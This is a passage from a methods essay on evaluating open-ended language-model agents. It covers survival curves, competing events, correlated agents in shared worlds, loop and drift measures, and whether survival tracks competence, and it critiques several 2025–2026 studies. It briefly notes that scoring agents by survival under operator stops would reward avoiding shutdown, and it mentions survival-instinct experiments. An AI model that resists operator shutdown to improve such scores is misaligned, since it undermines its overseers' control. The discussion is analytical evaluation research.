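| Death | How long does a run last before anything ends it? | 45% last to day 15; restricted mean 10.65 days |
| Competing event | How often does each kind of ending occur? | 15% die, operators stop 40%, 45% are still running |

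Coding stops as censoring gives the wrong restricted mean for survival without stops, which is 12.25 days here. Coding them as deaths gets the 45% right only because all eight agents would have died anyway, and it records those deaths four days too early. It also makes the same agent score worse under a stricter operator. If developers select agents by this score, they create an incentive to avoid shutdown.

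A competing event is one that prevents the event of interest from happening. *Statistical analysis of arthroplasty data* gives the example of a patient who dies with a working hip implant and so can never need a replacement. Researchers who censor such patients overestimate how often implants fail. The cumulative incidence avoids this by multiplying the share of runs still going at each time by the share of those that end in a particular way, then adding up the results. On day 6 the operators stop 8/20 = 40% of the runs. On day 10, 60% are still going and 3/12 of these die, which adds 0.60 × 0.25 = 15% deaths, compared with the 25% implied by the censored curve. *Modelling competing risks in nephrology research* describes figures like that 25% as estimates for an ideal world in which the competing event doesn't exist.

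The evaluator can also divide the lost time by cause. A restricted mean of 10.65 days means that the average run lost 4.35 of its 15 days. Operators' stops account for 3.6 of those days (eight of the 20 runs lost nine days each) and deaths for 0.75. Competing-event coding is the best default because it keeps these two figures separate, and readers can calculate the results under either of the other codings if the evaluator publishes the day and cause of every ending.

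### Agents that share a world

Unlike the ten runs in the first example, ten agents in one simulated world usually aren't independent, because they may compete for the same food, attack one another or live under the same laws.

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku et al., 2026) placed ten language-model agents in each of five copies of a simulated town for 15 days. Four towns each used a different model for all ten agents, and the fifth used a mixture of models. An agent died if it ran out of energy or if the others voted to remove it. At the end, all ten agents were alive in the Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash towns, none in the Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5-mini towns, and three in the mixed town.

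If the ten Claude agents and the ten Grok agents were independent observations, a split this extreme would arise by chance about once in 92,000 times. But these figures cover only one town per model, so the split could be due to some early accident in one town rather than to the model. Akkil and colleagues ran each configuration several times and saw the same broad outcome, which makes an accident less likely. They published figures from one representative run of each configuration and made no statistical claim about which model is better.

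Statisticians call it pseudoreplication when researchers count related observations as independent ones. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) gives the example of a network simulation that sends a million packets in one run, which is one experimental unit observed a million times. The design effect measures how much information the researcher loses:

design effect = 1 + ρ(n − 1),

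where n is the number of agents per world and ρ, the intraclass correlation, measures how alike agents in the same world are compared with agents in different worlds. With ten agents and ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 3.7, so the ten agents are worth about 2.7 independent ones. If ρ = 1 they all share one fate and are worth a single observation.

In *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026) tested whether conversation alone makes copies of a model change together. They gave eight copies of a Qwen model private briefs about a budget and let them talk in pairs for 30 rounds. Before and after, each copy answered a personality questionnaire unrelated to the budget. In one of two scenarios, answers shifted by an average of 1.68 points, compared with 0.76 for copies that had the same briefs but no conversation. Copies that, working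 alone, generated a similar amount of text shifted by 1.45, so much of the change may come from a longer history.

The estimated intraclass correlations ranged from −0.079 to 0.129, with a design effect of at most 1.91. At the top of that range, eight agents provide about as much information as four independent ones. These estimates are for questionnaire answers, and survival could be far more strongly correlated, especially where one agent's actions can starve or kill the rest. Zheng and colleagues conclude that each interacting population is one replicate. An evaluator can therefore compute one restricted mean per world and compare these means across worlds.

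Most studies have few worlds to compare. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) criticises earlier simulation studies for relying on single runs, and reports 30 runs with different random seeds. In *ASIWorld*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) put all the model configurations they tested into the same instance of a survival game, where they could trade and fight alongside one another, so each configuration's result depends partly on which rivals were present.

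Adding agents to each world doesn't solve this. A two-sided permutation test compares the observed split with all the possible ones. There are 20 ways to divide six worlds into two groups of three, so the test can't give a p-value below 2/20 = 0.10, even if every agent survives in one group and every agent dies in the other. With four worlds per group, the minimum falls to 2/70 ≈ 0.03. Standard errors adjusted for clustering are also unreliable with so few worlds, and *GYROval* (2026) cites a usual minimum of about 50 clusters.

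### Timing in a study of consistency

Survival methods work for any event that happens at most once per run. Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, used them to study when language-model agents give up waiting for a reward. The failures in their study are inconsistencies rather than deaths, and the agents had an assigned task. The study therefore shows what the methods can reveal, but it does not measure how long agents survive without a task.

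The experimenters adapted the Stanford marshmallow test, in which children could eat one treat at once or wait for two. At each of 20 steps, an agent answered either "I wait" or "I eat the marshmallow". Eating earned one point and ended the run, while waiting to the end earned two. The experimenters varied whether agents saw what their peers did, whether they had to question themselves before answering, and their persona's age and level of craving. This made 64 conditions for each of eight models, with 84,540 runs in all.

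Agents ate early in 14,025 runs, or 16.6%. The paper gives 17.6%, apparently because it averages the rates of the separate conditions. Runs that lasted to the end were censored at step 20. Besides drawing Kaplan–Meier curves, Bogdanov and colleagues fitted a model of the hazard at each step:

log(h/(1 − h)) = α_t + Xβ.

Here α_t is a baseline for step t, X records the model and conditions, and β measures their effects. A child persona multiplied the odds of eating by 8.65 compared with an adult one. If an adult persona had a 0.5% chance of eating at some step, a child persona would have about a 4.2% chance. Compulsory self-questioning raised the odds by 10%, and seeing peers made almost no difference.

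Models with similar final survival rates differed in how their hazard changed over time. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B had 1,363 early claims with a classified reason, and Mistral's Devstral-Small had 1,183. If the eight models had equal numbers of runs, about 87% of GPT-OSS-20B's runs and 89% of Devstral's lasted. GPT-OSS-20B belonged to a group that failed mostly in the first few steps, whereas Devstral's hazard rose again between steps 14 and 19. An operator could screen out many early failures with a ten-step trial, but it would miss that second rise, so an agent like Devstral would need continued monitoring.

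The reasons agents gave also changed with time. They cited impulse or craving in 42.6% of failures in the first six steps, but in only 16.0% of failures in the last six. In those later failures, 42.4% of explanations weighed costs and benefits and 19.7% cited fatigue. Bogdanov and colleagues think the models were probably reproducing how people write about waiting, and don't take the explanations as evidence of real tiredness.

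The study reports a median time to eating of about 17 steps, which can't be the median for all runs because most agents never ate. Its restricted mean of 16.47 steps is slightly too low for a 20-step limit, since the 82.45% of runs that lasted would alone contribute 16.49 steps. The mean would be consistent if it were measured to step 19, which fits the study's numbering from 0 to 19. The study also groups models by hazard shape, but it lists Qwen3-235B under both "near-flat" and "early-spike".

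Calling every early claim an inconsistency is questionable too. An agent told to act as a child who craves marshmallows is arguably playing its part when it eats one at the first step, and it hasn't yet broken any commitment to wait. A claim after many steps of waiting is better evidence of inconsistency.

The regression assumes that β changes the odds by the same factor at every step, so it can't represent a model that becomes risky only near the end. The evidence on timing therefore comes from the separate curves for each model. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025), an earlier analysis of 36,951 conversation turns from nine models, found that important measures of conversational drift violated a similar assumption, proportional hazards. An evaluator should therefore plot the hazard before summarising a difference between agents in a single ratio.

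Agents that could see their peers were also not independent of one another. Bogdanov and colleagues describe no correction for this, so their p-values for small effects, such as the factor of 1.10 for self-questioning, may be too low. The differences between personas are large enough that they would probably remain significant after a moderate correction.

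## Measuring continued interaction and behavioural stability

A survival curve shows when runs end but not what the agent does before then. An agent that repeats one useless action for 15 days has the same survival time as one that spends 15 days building a village. Evaluators therefore also measure how long an agent keeps interacting and how much its behaviour changes.

Persistence of interaction is how long an agent keeps acting on its surroundings or other agents in response to them. It is easy to confuse with how often the harness calls the model or how often the model produces an action, both of which are simpler to count.

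### Being called, acting and responding

Suppose a harness calls an agent every ten minutes for a day, or 144 times. The agent acts on 96 of these calls and otherwise replies that it has nothing to do. The number of calls depends only on the harness's timer. The activity rate, 96/144 = 67%, depends on the agent, but a script that posts the same message at every call would score 100%.

An agent responds to its surroundings if its actions depend on what it observes. In a simulation, the evaluator can test this by saving the state before a decision, changing something that ought to matter, such as whether a door is open, and letting the agent decide again. Some agents choose differently each time anyway, so the evaluator also repeats each decision with nothing changed. If the agent switches action in 40 of 50 altered decisions and 10 of 50 unaltered ones, the alterations raised the switching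 rate by 60 percentage points.

Nobody can rewind a live deployment, so there the evaluator has to estimate responsiveness from the log. Hafez, Nazeri and Wei (2026), in *Toward Measuring Structural Drift in LLM Communication Loops*, propose a ratio for this. Applied to an agent's replies, it is

1 − H(A′ | A, O) / H(A′ | A),

where A is the agent's last action, O is what it then observes, A′ is its next action and H is entropy, the remaining uncertainty in bits. Suppose that, given its last action, an agent is equally likely to take any of four next actions (2 bits). If knowing the observation narrows these to two equally likely ones (1 bit), the ratio is 1 − 1/2 = 0.5.

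Hafez and colleagues calculated the ratio for conversations between people, between people and language models, and between language models. The ratio fell by a median of 87% to 92% when they replaced messages with others from the same conversation, depending on how they chose the replacements. This suggests that the ratio detects a real dependence between neighbouring messages, but it needs long records. In the 58 conversations between a person and a model, the person's messages measurably contributed to the model's next reply in only 36, and the other 22 were inconclusive. One person held all 58 conversations, so these figures may not generalise.

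An evaluator can calculate responsiveness in successive stretches of a run and note when it first falls to the level expected by chance. This time can be censored in the same way as a survival time. Unlike a dead agent, an unresponsive one may start responding again, so the share of responsive stretches is also worth reporting.

The ratio is undefined when an agent's last action fully determines its next one, because H(A′ | A) is then zero. An agent stuck in a perfect loop therefore gets no score, so loops have to be measured separately.

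### Loops and dwell

Counting how often an agent uses each action doesn't reveal a loop. An agent that alternates left, right, left, right has an action entropy of 1 bit, the same as an agent that picks left or right by coin flip at every step. A simple way to detect loops is to measure the share of steps at which the agent repeats what it did k steps earlier. With k = 2, the alternating agent scores 100% and the coin-flipper about 50%. The evaluator can try several values of k and compare each result with the score for the same actions in shuffled order.

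Dwell is the number of consecutive steps an agent spends in one place. It is high for an agent that has stopped moving but low for one that paces between two rooms, so evaluators have to consider dwell and repetition together.

A high loop score doesn't necessarily mean that something has gone wrong. In *ReCoN-Ipsundrum*, Sanyal (2026) built three versions of a small agent with fixed rules to study proposed indicators of machine consciousness, without claiming that any version was conscious. One version had "affect", a pair of internal variables standing in for how good and how aroused the agent feels. Sanyal put each version in a grid world for 200 steps with no external reward, only a built-in novelty bonus. He counted a "scan event" whenever the agent turned on the spot at least twice within three steps, and calculated a limit-cycle score, which measures how strongly the agent's behaviour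 repeats.

The version with affect averaged 31.4 scan events, compared with 0.9 for the version without it, and had a limit-cycle score of 7.6 (95% interval 1.2 to 16.7). Sanyal interprets this as structured investigation rather than aimless dithering, because the agent's actions were less random than a random baseline's (entropy of 1.29 against 1.99) and its long stays in one place were shorter (2.7 against 8.97).

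There are two reasons to be cautious about that reading. All three versions saw about the same number of distinct views, between 136 and 140, so the extra scanning didn't help the agent see more. The affect version's scoring rule also penalises moving forward when arousal is high, which could make the agent turn on the spot whether or not it learns anything. An evaluator would want evidence that the agent gained something from a loop, such as better choices afterwards, before calling it an investigation.

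### Conversations that continue while their content narrows

Language models can keep responding to each other while having less and less to say. Anthropic reported an example in the May 2025 system card, or published test report, for Claude Opus 4. It connected two copies of the model and gave them minimal prompts such as "You have complete freedom". In 90–100% of the conversations, the copies soon began discussing consciousness and their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by 30 turns most conversations had reached themes of cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, strings of emoji or messages of blank space. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor. An attractor is a state that a system tends to settle into from many starting points.

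Anthropic counted words and emoji in 200 of these conversations, each 30 turns long. The word "consciousness" appeared in every one, 95.7 times on average, and "dance" appeared in 99% of them. Averages can mislead when a few conversations are extreme. The spiral emoji appeared 15.0 times per conversation on average, or about 3,000 times in all, but 2,725 of those were in a single conversation. The share of conversations that contained it, 16.5%, better describes the typical case.

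These agents kept interacting by any of the measures above. The harness called them and they produced messages, but each message echoed the last. Only a measure of content would show this narrowing. An evaluator could track the share of words in each message that are new to the conversation. If 60 of the 200 words in message 5 are new, and none of the 12 words in message 28 are, that share has fallen from 30% to zero while the message count has risen.

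The harness also determined how long the conversations lasted. When Anthropic let the models end the exchange, they did so after about seven turns, typically after they had discussed philosophy and expressed gratitude but before they turned to emoji and silence. The thirty-turn conversations therefore showed what the models did when they couldn't leave, and an evaluator who wants to measure persistence should give the agent a way to stop.

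The model also reached the attractor state when it was given a task or a role, as in Anthropic's automated safety tests, where about 13% of interactions reached it within 50 turns.

Later studies looked for attractors in other models. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) had six models talk to copies of themselves for 60 messages, and several converged on the spiritual state. The models gave the safest answers on the study's tests after conversations that reached this state, so narrower content isn't necessarily a sign of worse conduct.

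In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) studied 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics. They converted each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content and style, and subtracted the average embedding for its topic. Copies of the same model started in a shared region of the embedding space and drifted towards one typical of that model, so different models tended to end up in different regions. Claude Haiku, for example, commented on the conversation itself far more than the other models did.

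To test whether these regions are separate, Ko and Geiping divided the average squared distance between a model's final messages and those of the nearest other model by the spread of the model's own final messages. They treated values above 1 as a sign of separation, and every model scored between 1.50 and 4.08. However, the average squared distance between two groups of points equals the squared distance between their centres plus the spread of both groups. The score is therefore above 1 for almost any data. Two models with the same centre and spread would score 2, and four of the eight models scored below 2.

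Ko and Geiping's repeated runs provide better evidence. Selected debates returned to similar regions with three different random seeds, and the models still separated from one another when the researchers replaced the supporter and opponent roles with a neutral one.

When two different models debated, each usually moved part of the way towards the region its partner reaches when debating itself. GPT-4.1 nano moved 66.5% of the way on average and Claude Haiku only 26.6%. How much an agent changes depends partly on the agents it interacts with, so an evaluator who measures stability in a shared world should report which other agents were present.

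### Drift within a run and consistency between runs

Behavioural stability is how little an agent's behaviour changes within one run, whereas run-to-run consistency is how similar its behaviour is across separate runs from the same start. An agent that spends 80% of its actions on building in the first half of every run and 20% in the second half is consistent between runs but unstable within each. Another agent might spend 80% on building throughout one run and 20% throughout the next, which makes it stable within runs but inconsistent between them. Both agents average 50% over the two runs, so the average alone cannot be used to tell them apart.

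Claude Opus 4 resembles the first agent, because its conversations changed a great deal from start to finish but in much the same way each time. An operator who has watched ten runs of such an agent has a good idea of what the eleventh will look like at turn 30, even though the agent's behaviour is unstable within each run.

Which aspect of behaviour is stable matters as much. An agent's actions (such as which tools it uses), its style of expression, and the norms its choices follow (such as whether it shares food or keeps promises) can change independently. In Ko and Geiping's debates, supporters and opponents played by Grok 4.1 ended up close together in embedding space while their stances stayed apart. Someone who measured only the similarity of the messages would have concluded that the two sides were converging.

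Questionnaires can track an agent's stated beliefs. Lopez-Sola and colleagues gave eight models an 18-item survey about whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive, ten times each, and found little variation between repeats. Prompting the model to act as a philosopher barely changed the scores, but prompting it to act as a tax accountant who helps clients evade tax lowered its ratings of the world as good and safe. However, what a model says about its values is weak evidence of how it will act, as Kang and colleagues found when every model they tested promised to follow the rules. A better way to measure norms is to put the agent in the same kind of dilemma early and late in a run and compare its choices.

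### Measuring the amount of change

For text, the usual measure is the cosine similarity of two embeddings, which is the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers, divided by the product of their lengths. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but for the short embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3), the similarity is (12 + 12)/(5 × 5) = 0.96, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. The score stays high when a text is paraphrased, but it can also be high for "I will share the food" and "I will not share the food", which differ by one word and describe opposite norms.

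Evaluators can compare sequences of tool calls using edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into another. If an agent's routine changes from list–read–write–message to list–write–message, the distance is 1, and dividing by the length of the longer sequence gives 0.25. Edit distance also depends on the order of calls. Read–write–read–write and write–read–write–read each contain two reads and two writes, but the distance between them is 2, or 0.5 after dividing by the length.

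Jensen–Shannon divergence compares how often the agent chooses each action in two periods. If P and Q are the two sets of frequencies and M is their average, it is

JSD = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M),

where each sum runs over the possible actions. It ranges from 0, when the frequencies are identical, to 1 bit, when the two periods have no actions in common. For the agent that goes from 80% building to 20% within every run, the divergence between the two halves is 0.28 bits and the divergence between runs is 0. For the other agent, these figures are reversed.

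A low divergence is not necessarily good. An agent stuck in a loop uses the same actions at the same rates in every period, so its divergence is 0. A sensible change in behaviour can also produce a high divergence. For example, an agent might only forage while food is scarce and only build once its stores are full. P is then 100% foraging, Q is 100% building, and M is half of each. Both sums come to log₂(1/0.5) = 1, so the divergence is 1 bit, the maximum.

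Small samples also produce divergence when the agent's behaviour has not changed. If an agent chooses between two actions at random and splits them 6–4 in one period and 4–6 in the next, the divergence is 0.03 bits. An evaluator can find how much divergence chance would produce by shuffling the actions between the two periods many times and recalculating it each time, although this is only approximate when successive actions depend on one another.

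### Separating adaptation from drift

Drift is a gradual change in behaviour over a run that the circumstances do not call for. To tell it from adaptation, the evaluator compares what the agent does in matched situations, as in these two invented cases:

| | Adapting agent | Drifting agent |
|---|---|---|
| Food low, week 1 | 90% of steps, always forages | 50% of steps, always forages |
| Food high, week 1 | 10% of steps, always builds | 50% of steps, always builds |
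| Food low, week 2 | 10% of steps, always forages | 50% of steps, always builds |
| Food high, week 2 | 90% of steps, always builds | 50% of steps, always forages |
| Divergence over all steps | 0.53 bits | 0 bits |
| Divergence within each situation | 0 bits | 1 bit |

The adapting agent follows the same rule in both weeks, but its overall behaviour changes because food becomes plentiful. The drifting agent reverses its rule and starts building when it should look for food, but it forages half the time in both weeks, so the overall divergence is zero. An evaluator who looked only at the overall figures would flag the adapting agent and miss the drifting one.

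The matched figure averages the divergence within each situation that occurs in both periods, and an open-ended world may have few such situations. If the evaluator can save copies of the agent, a better method is to take one copy from the start of the run and one from the end and give both the same 50 test situations, several times each. Only the copies are tested, so the original agent can continue undisturbed.

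Even in matched situations, an evaluator can mistake learning for drift. For example, an agent that learns in week 1 that a berry is poisonous will pass the same bush without eating in week 2. The evaluator can check by giving the early copy of the agent the missing fact. If it then behaves like the late copy, the new knowledge probably explains the change. If the result is still unclear, someone has to judge whether the change was justified, and that should be reported as a judgment.

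### The Agent Stability Index

Because behaviour can change in so many respects, it is tempting to combine them into one number. Rath (2026), in *Agent Drift*, proposes an Agent Stability Index for groups of language-model agents that carry out business tasks. It has twelve dimensions in four weighted groups:

| Group and weight | Dimensions | Use for a single task-free agent |
|---|---|---|
| Response consistency, 0.30 | Similarity of answers to equivalent inputs; similarity of reasoning; match between confidence and accuracy | Partial, since accuracy needs right answers |
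| Tool use, 0.25 | Choice of tools; order of tools; settings given to tools | Full |
| Coordination, 0.25 | Agreement between agents; messages per handover; specialisation | None |
| Behavioural boundaries, 0.20 | Length of output; new kinds of error; human interventions | Partial, since errors need a standard |

Each dimension runs from 0 to 1, with 1 meaning perfect stability. The index is a weighted sum of the average score in each group. The agents' first 20 interactions serve as the baseline. Rath calculates the index over rolling windows of 50 interactions and declares drift when it stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row.

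Rath gives no basis for the weights or the threshold, and they produce odd results. If the three tool-use dimensions drop to 0 and the rest stay at 1, the agents are choosing different tools, in a different order, with different settings. Yet the index is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, which isn't below the threshold, so there is no alarm. If only the human-intervention dimension drops to 0, the index is still 0.93, although Rath calls that dimension the ultimate indicator of drift.

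Rath's data come from a simulation of 847 workflows in business automation, finance and compliance, with the characteristics of GPT-4 and two Claude 3 models built in. The first detectable drift appeared after a median of 73 interactions, and task success was 87.3% in stable systems and 50.6% in drifting ones. These results follow from the simulation's assumptions, so although they may turn out to be right, they aren't evidence about how often deployed agents drift. The paper makes this less clear by describing its data as coming from enterprise applications in financial services.

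The comparison between stable and drifting systems is also partly circular. Drifting systems needed 0.98 human interventions per task, compared with 0.31 for stable systems, but interventions are one of the twelve dimensions that define drift. Conflicts between agents and the amount of text produced also increased, and these measures overlap with two other dimensions.

The individual measures are more useful than the total. For a single agent with no task, an evaluator can calculate the tool-use measures and output length from Rath's list in matched situations where possible, and report each separately. A fixed baseline from the first 20 interactions is risky because an agent that spends them setting up its memory will appear to drift as soon as it starts doing anything else.

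### Does drift level off?

In Rath's simulation, drift accelerates. The index falls by 0.08 per 50 interactions over the first 100 interactions and by 0.19 per 50 between interactions 300 and 400. Rath leaves open whether real systems would eventually settle into a new equilibrium.

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, measured drift in real models and found that it levelled off. In one experiment, three open-weight models had to write exactly three bullet points in a formal tone while the user pressed them over eight turns to be more conversational and add personal anecdotes. In the other, models played customers who were shopping or booking flights. At each turn, the researchers compared the model's probabilities for the next pieces of text with those of GPT-4.1, which they used as a stand-in for behaviour that remains consistent with the goal. They measured the difference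 with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D, which is 0 when the two models' probabilities are identical and has no upper limit.

D fluctuated around a level specific to each model instead of growing steadily. To estimate that level, they fitted a line to the change from one turn to the next,

D_{t+1} − D_t = a + b·D_t,

and solved for the point where the expected change is zero, D* = −a/b. If b is negative, high values tend to fall and low values tend to rise, which they interpret as a restoring force. Reminding the model of its goal lowered the estimated level for Llama 3.1 8B from 20.4 to 17.6.

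This method can find an equilibrium where none exists. Take the invented series 10, 13, 12, 15, 14, 17, 16, 19, which fluctuates but rises by an average of about one point per turn. The fitted line has b = −0.39 and D* = 17.1, even though the series has already passed that level and is still rising. The fluctuations cause this, because a value that is high by chance tends to be followed by a lower one. With only eight turns, it is hard to tell a real equilibrium from a slow rise. In the bullet-point experiment, the models also changed their behaviour at turn 8, when the conflicting instructions became impossible to reconcile. The experiment ended at that turn, so it doesn't show what happened next.

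A steady D wouldn't prove that behaviour is steady, just as a walker who stays exactly five kilometres from a town may be circling it rather than standing still. An equilibrium can also be undesirable, as when two models exchange blank messages indefinitely.

Rath simulated hundreds of interactions among several agents under his own assumptions, while Dongre and colleagues observed real models over short conversations, so the two papers don't directly contradict each other. For short conversations, Dongre and colleagues' result deserves more weight because they measured it. Neither paper shows what happens to a real agent after several hundred cycles, and both assume a goal. A task-free agent has no goal-consistent reference model, so an evaluator would have to compare it with its own earlier behaviour.

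### Szeider's 18 runs

Szeider's main finding about models without a task concerns how consistently they behave from run to run. The table shows, for each model, the number of runs in which the agent built projects (production), experimented on its own behaviour (self-inquiry) or philosophised about its own nature (conceptualisation).

| Model | Temperature | Production | Self-inquiry | Conceptualisation | Messages to operator per run |
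|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2.3 |
| o3 | 0.1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Grok 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 8.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.15 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 7.7 |

In one Gemini run that illustrates self-inquiry, the agent wrote a description of itself and then tested whether it could predict its own behaviour. It predicted that its first action in cycle 9 would be a message to the operator about predictability, but it began the cycle by reading its self-description. It recorded the prediction as false and planned a new test in which it would predict only the type of action.

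Three of the six models stayed with one pattern in all three runs. When all the runs are compared in pairs, both runs show the same pattern in 11 of the 18 pairs from the same model (61%) and in 37 of the 135 pairs from different models (27%). Knowing the model therefore helps to predict the pattern, though these percentages are rough because each model had only three runs. They also rest on Szeider's own sorting, for which he reports no second rater.

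The activity measures also varied widely. Grok 4 averaged 16.0 memory operations per run, and Opus 4.1 averaged 38.7. Sonnet 4 wrote about 35,800 characters of structured reflection per run, and o3 wrote about 500. These figures describe how the agents used their cycles. Runs were limited to ten cycles and agents could not end them early, so the experiment can't show how long any agent would have kept going.

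Ten cycles is also too few to show much about drift. Szeider's harness advised the agent when its reflections became too similar, at cosine similarities of 70% and 80%, but he notes that this rarely happened in runs of this length. It might happen more often in longer runs, and the advice would then discourage the repetition that the evaluator is trying to measure.

Low temperature may explain part of the consistency. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into choosing each piece of text, and Szeider set it between 0 and 0.2. In *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, Nicholson (2026) gave GPT-4o mini the same prompts 20 or 30 times each. At a temperature of 0, the number of distinct answers was 24% of the number of runs, or about seven different answers in 30 runs. At 0.7, it was 99%. Nicholson counted any change in wording as a new answer, so these figures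 exaggerate differences in meaning. They also come from single prompts, so they don't measure how small early differences could grow or fade over a ten-cycle run.

Temperature alone can't explain Szeider's results. Grok 4 ran at 0 and showed all three patterns, while Opus 4.1 ran at 0.2 and showed only one, so differences between models must play some part. But we can't tell from the study whether GPT-5 would still build projects in every run at a higher temperature.

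The operator may also have influenced the models. Sonnet 4, Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro sent the most messages, and none of their nine runs built a project, whereas seven of the other models' nine runs did. The operator's replies were brief but not neutral. Opus 4.1, for example, ended by reflecting on finite conversations after the operator said he was mortal. Models inclined to philosophy may ask more questions, or the operator's answers may have made them more philosophical.

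Szeider also had each model rate all 18 run histories on a ten-point scale of conscious experience. The ratings show how unreliable a model can be as a judge of another agent's behaviour. Ratings of the same history ranged from 1 to 9 depending on the model, and the correlation between raters was only 0.23. GPT-5's ratings averaged 1.6 and Sonnet 4's averaged 6.9. Conscious experience is unusually hard to rate, and models may agree more about tone or tool use. Still, an evaluator who uses a model to score stability should have at least two different models score the same runs and report how closely they agree.

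A follow-up study could remove several of these uncertainties with modest resources by running each model at least ten times at both a low and a normal temperature, giving every agent an action that ends the run, and setting the limit at several hundred cycles. The evaluator could then treat the time at which an agent chooses to stop as a result and analyse it with the same survival curves as any other ending. A second set of runs without an operator would show how much the replies matter.

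## Testing whether the measures track competence

An evaluator can know how long an agent lasted and how much its behaviour changed without knowing whether it is good at anything. Competence is a construct, a quality that people can't observe directly and have to infer from what they can observe, as teachers infer reading ability from test answers. A measure has construct validity if it measures the concept it is supposed to measure.

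Social scientists have two ways to check whether a measure tracks the intended concept. A measure has convergent validity if it agrees closely with other measures of the same concept, and discriminant validity if it agrees less closely with measures of different concepts. If survival time measures competence, agents that survive longer should also do better on independent tests of competence. Survival time should be less closely related to message length or how often the harness calls the agent.

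*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) applied both checks to 56 benchmarks, using 53 language models. One benchmark, BBQ, is meant to measure social bias. In one example, a man and a woman both go to the gym, and the model must say which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model may get this wrong because it is biased or because it reasons badly. The models' ranking by BBQ accuracy was closer to their rankings on the reasoning benchmarks than to their rankings on the other bias benchmarks.

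Desai and colleagues also found that benchmarks with the same scoring format tended to rank models alike, and that a shared format predicted agreement better than a shared concept. The effect was strongest for benchmarks on which a language model graded free-form answers. If one model grades both the stability of a run and the agent's test answers, the two scores may therefore agree because they share a grader. Scoring the tests with a program that checks for a known result is safer.

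### Running the test

The evaluator should first write down the claim that survival time is supposed to support. The weakest claim is that agents that die early are broken. A stronger one is that survival time ranks working agents by competence, and a still stronger one is that any change that makes an agent live longer also makes it more competent. Each claim needs different evidence. It also helps to decide in advance which result would count against the claim, such as a correlation below 0.5 between survival time and competence among working agents.

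The next step is to collect agents that range from weak to strong, with several in the middle, and add two baselines to the no-op agent. A random agent shows what acting without judgment achieves. A scripted agent might follow a single rule, such as "eat when hungry, otherwise stand still". If the scripted agent survives as long as the best language model but can't do anything else, survival in that environment doesn't require the competence the evaluator cares about.

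The evaluator then scores every agent on probe tasks, which have a known success condition and play no part in the run. In a simulated town, a probe might ask the agent to plan a route around a closed road or mend a tool from written instructions. The evaluator should give the probes to saved copies of the agents, as in the tests for drift. An agent that has died still needs a score, which the evaluator can get by testing its last saved copy. Giving dead agents zero would make survival and competence agree by definition.

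The probes should also vary in length. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), six mostly older language models solved every two-step version of a tool-using task, but none solved more than a third of the 16-step versions. With only two-step probes, those six would have tied, leaving no ranking to test a proxy against. The ranking also changed with length. GPT-4o-mini solved 100% of the four-step versions and Llama 3.3 70B solved 93%, but at eight steps GPT-4o-mini solved 20% and Llama solved 67%.

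Probes have to measure what an agent gets done, not how long it works. *AgentTime* (2026) points out that an agent told to work for ten minutes may stop early or sleep through the rest. Probes also shouldn't require the agent to risk its life. In one scenario from *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), agents had to cross a lethal zone to fetch treasure. Failing a probe like that may show caution rather than incompetence.

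Once every agent has both scores, the evaluator calculates the correlation between them, which runs from −1 to 1, separately for each environment, because pooling the environments can reverse the result. Suppose three agents in a mild world survive for 12, 13 and 14 days and score 9, 8 and 7 on the probes, while three in a harsh world survive for 2, 3 and 4 days and score 3, 2 and 1. In each world, the agents that live longer score lower, and the correlation is −1. Across all six agents, it is 0.91, because the more competent agents happen to be in the mild world.

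A correlation from a few agents is also very uncertain. For an observed value of 0.6, the usual approximate 95% interval runs from −0.05 to 0.89 with ten agents and from 0.31 to 0.79 with thirty. Noise in the scores makes matters worse by pulling the correlation towards zero:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of survival × reliability of probes).

Reliability here is the correlation between two repeated measurements of the same agents. It might be 0.5 for survival times, if each agent had only a few runs, and 0.8 for probe scores. A true correlation of 0.8 between survival times and probe scores would then appear as about 0.51. A low observed correlation can therefore result from too few runs, even when survival time is a good proxy for competence.

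Differences between agents may have many causes, so the evaluator should also damage one agent on purpose, for example by replacing some of its actions with random ones, and see whether its survival time falls. In an invented example, an intact agent solves 45 of 50 probes and survives for 14.2 days on average. With 10% random actions it solves 38 and survives for 14.1 days, with 30% it solves 24 and survives for 13.9, and with 50% it solves 12 and survives for 6.1. An evaluator using only survival time would detect the severe damage at 50%, but not the loss of almost half the agent's problem-solving ability at 30%. The evaluator can also leave the agent intact and remove some of the food. If survival time then falls while probe scores stay the same, survival times from towns with different amounts of food aren't comparable.

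The last step is to repeat the test in new environments and with other harnesses. *ReLiveGym* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran agents built on eight models through simulated weeks of real news, market data and social-media posts. It found that the best way for an agent to decide when to act varied between tasks and sometimes between models. A harness that helps an agent survive in one setting may therefore be a poor choice in another, which can change how closely survival tracks competence.

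### When one agent produces the correlation

Even a careful test can give a misleading figure if one agent is very different from the rest. Here are five invented agents:

| Agent | Survival (days) | Probe score (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 12 | 9 |
| C | 13 | 8 |
| D | 14 | 9 |
| E | 15 | 8 |

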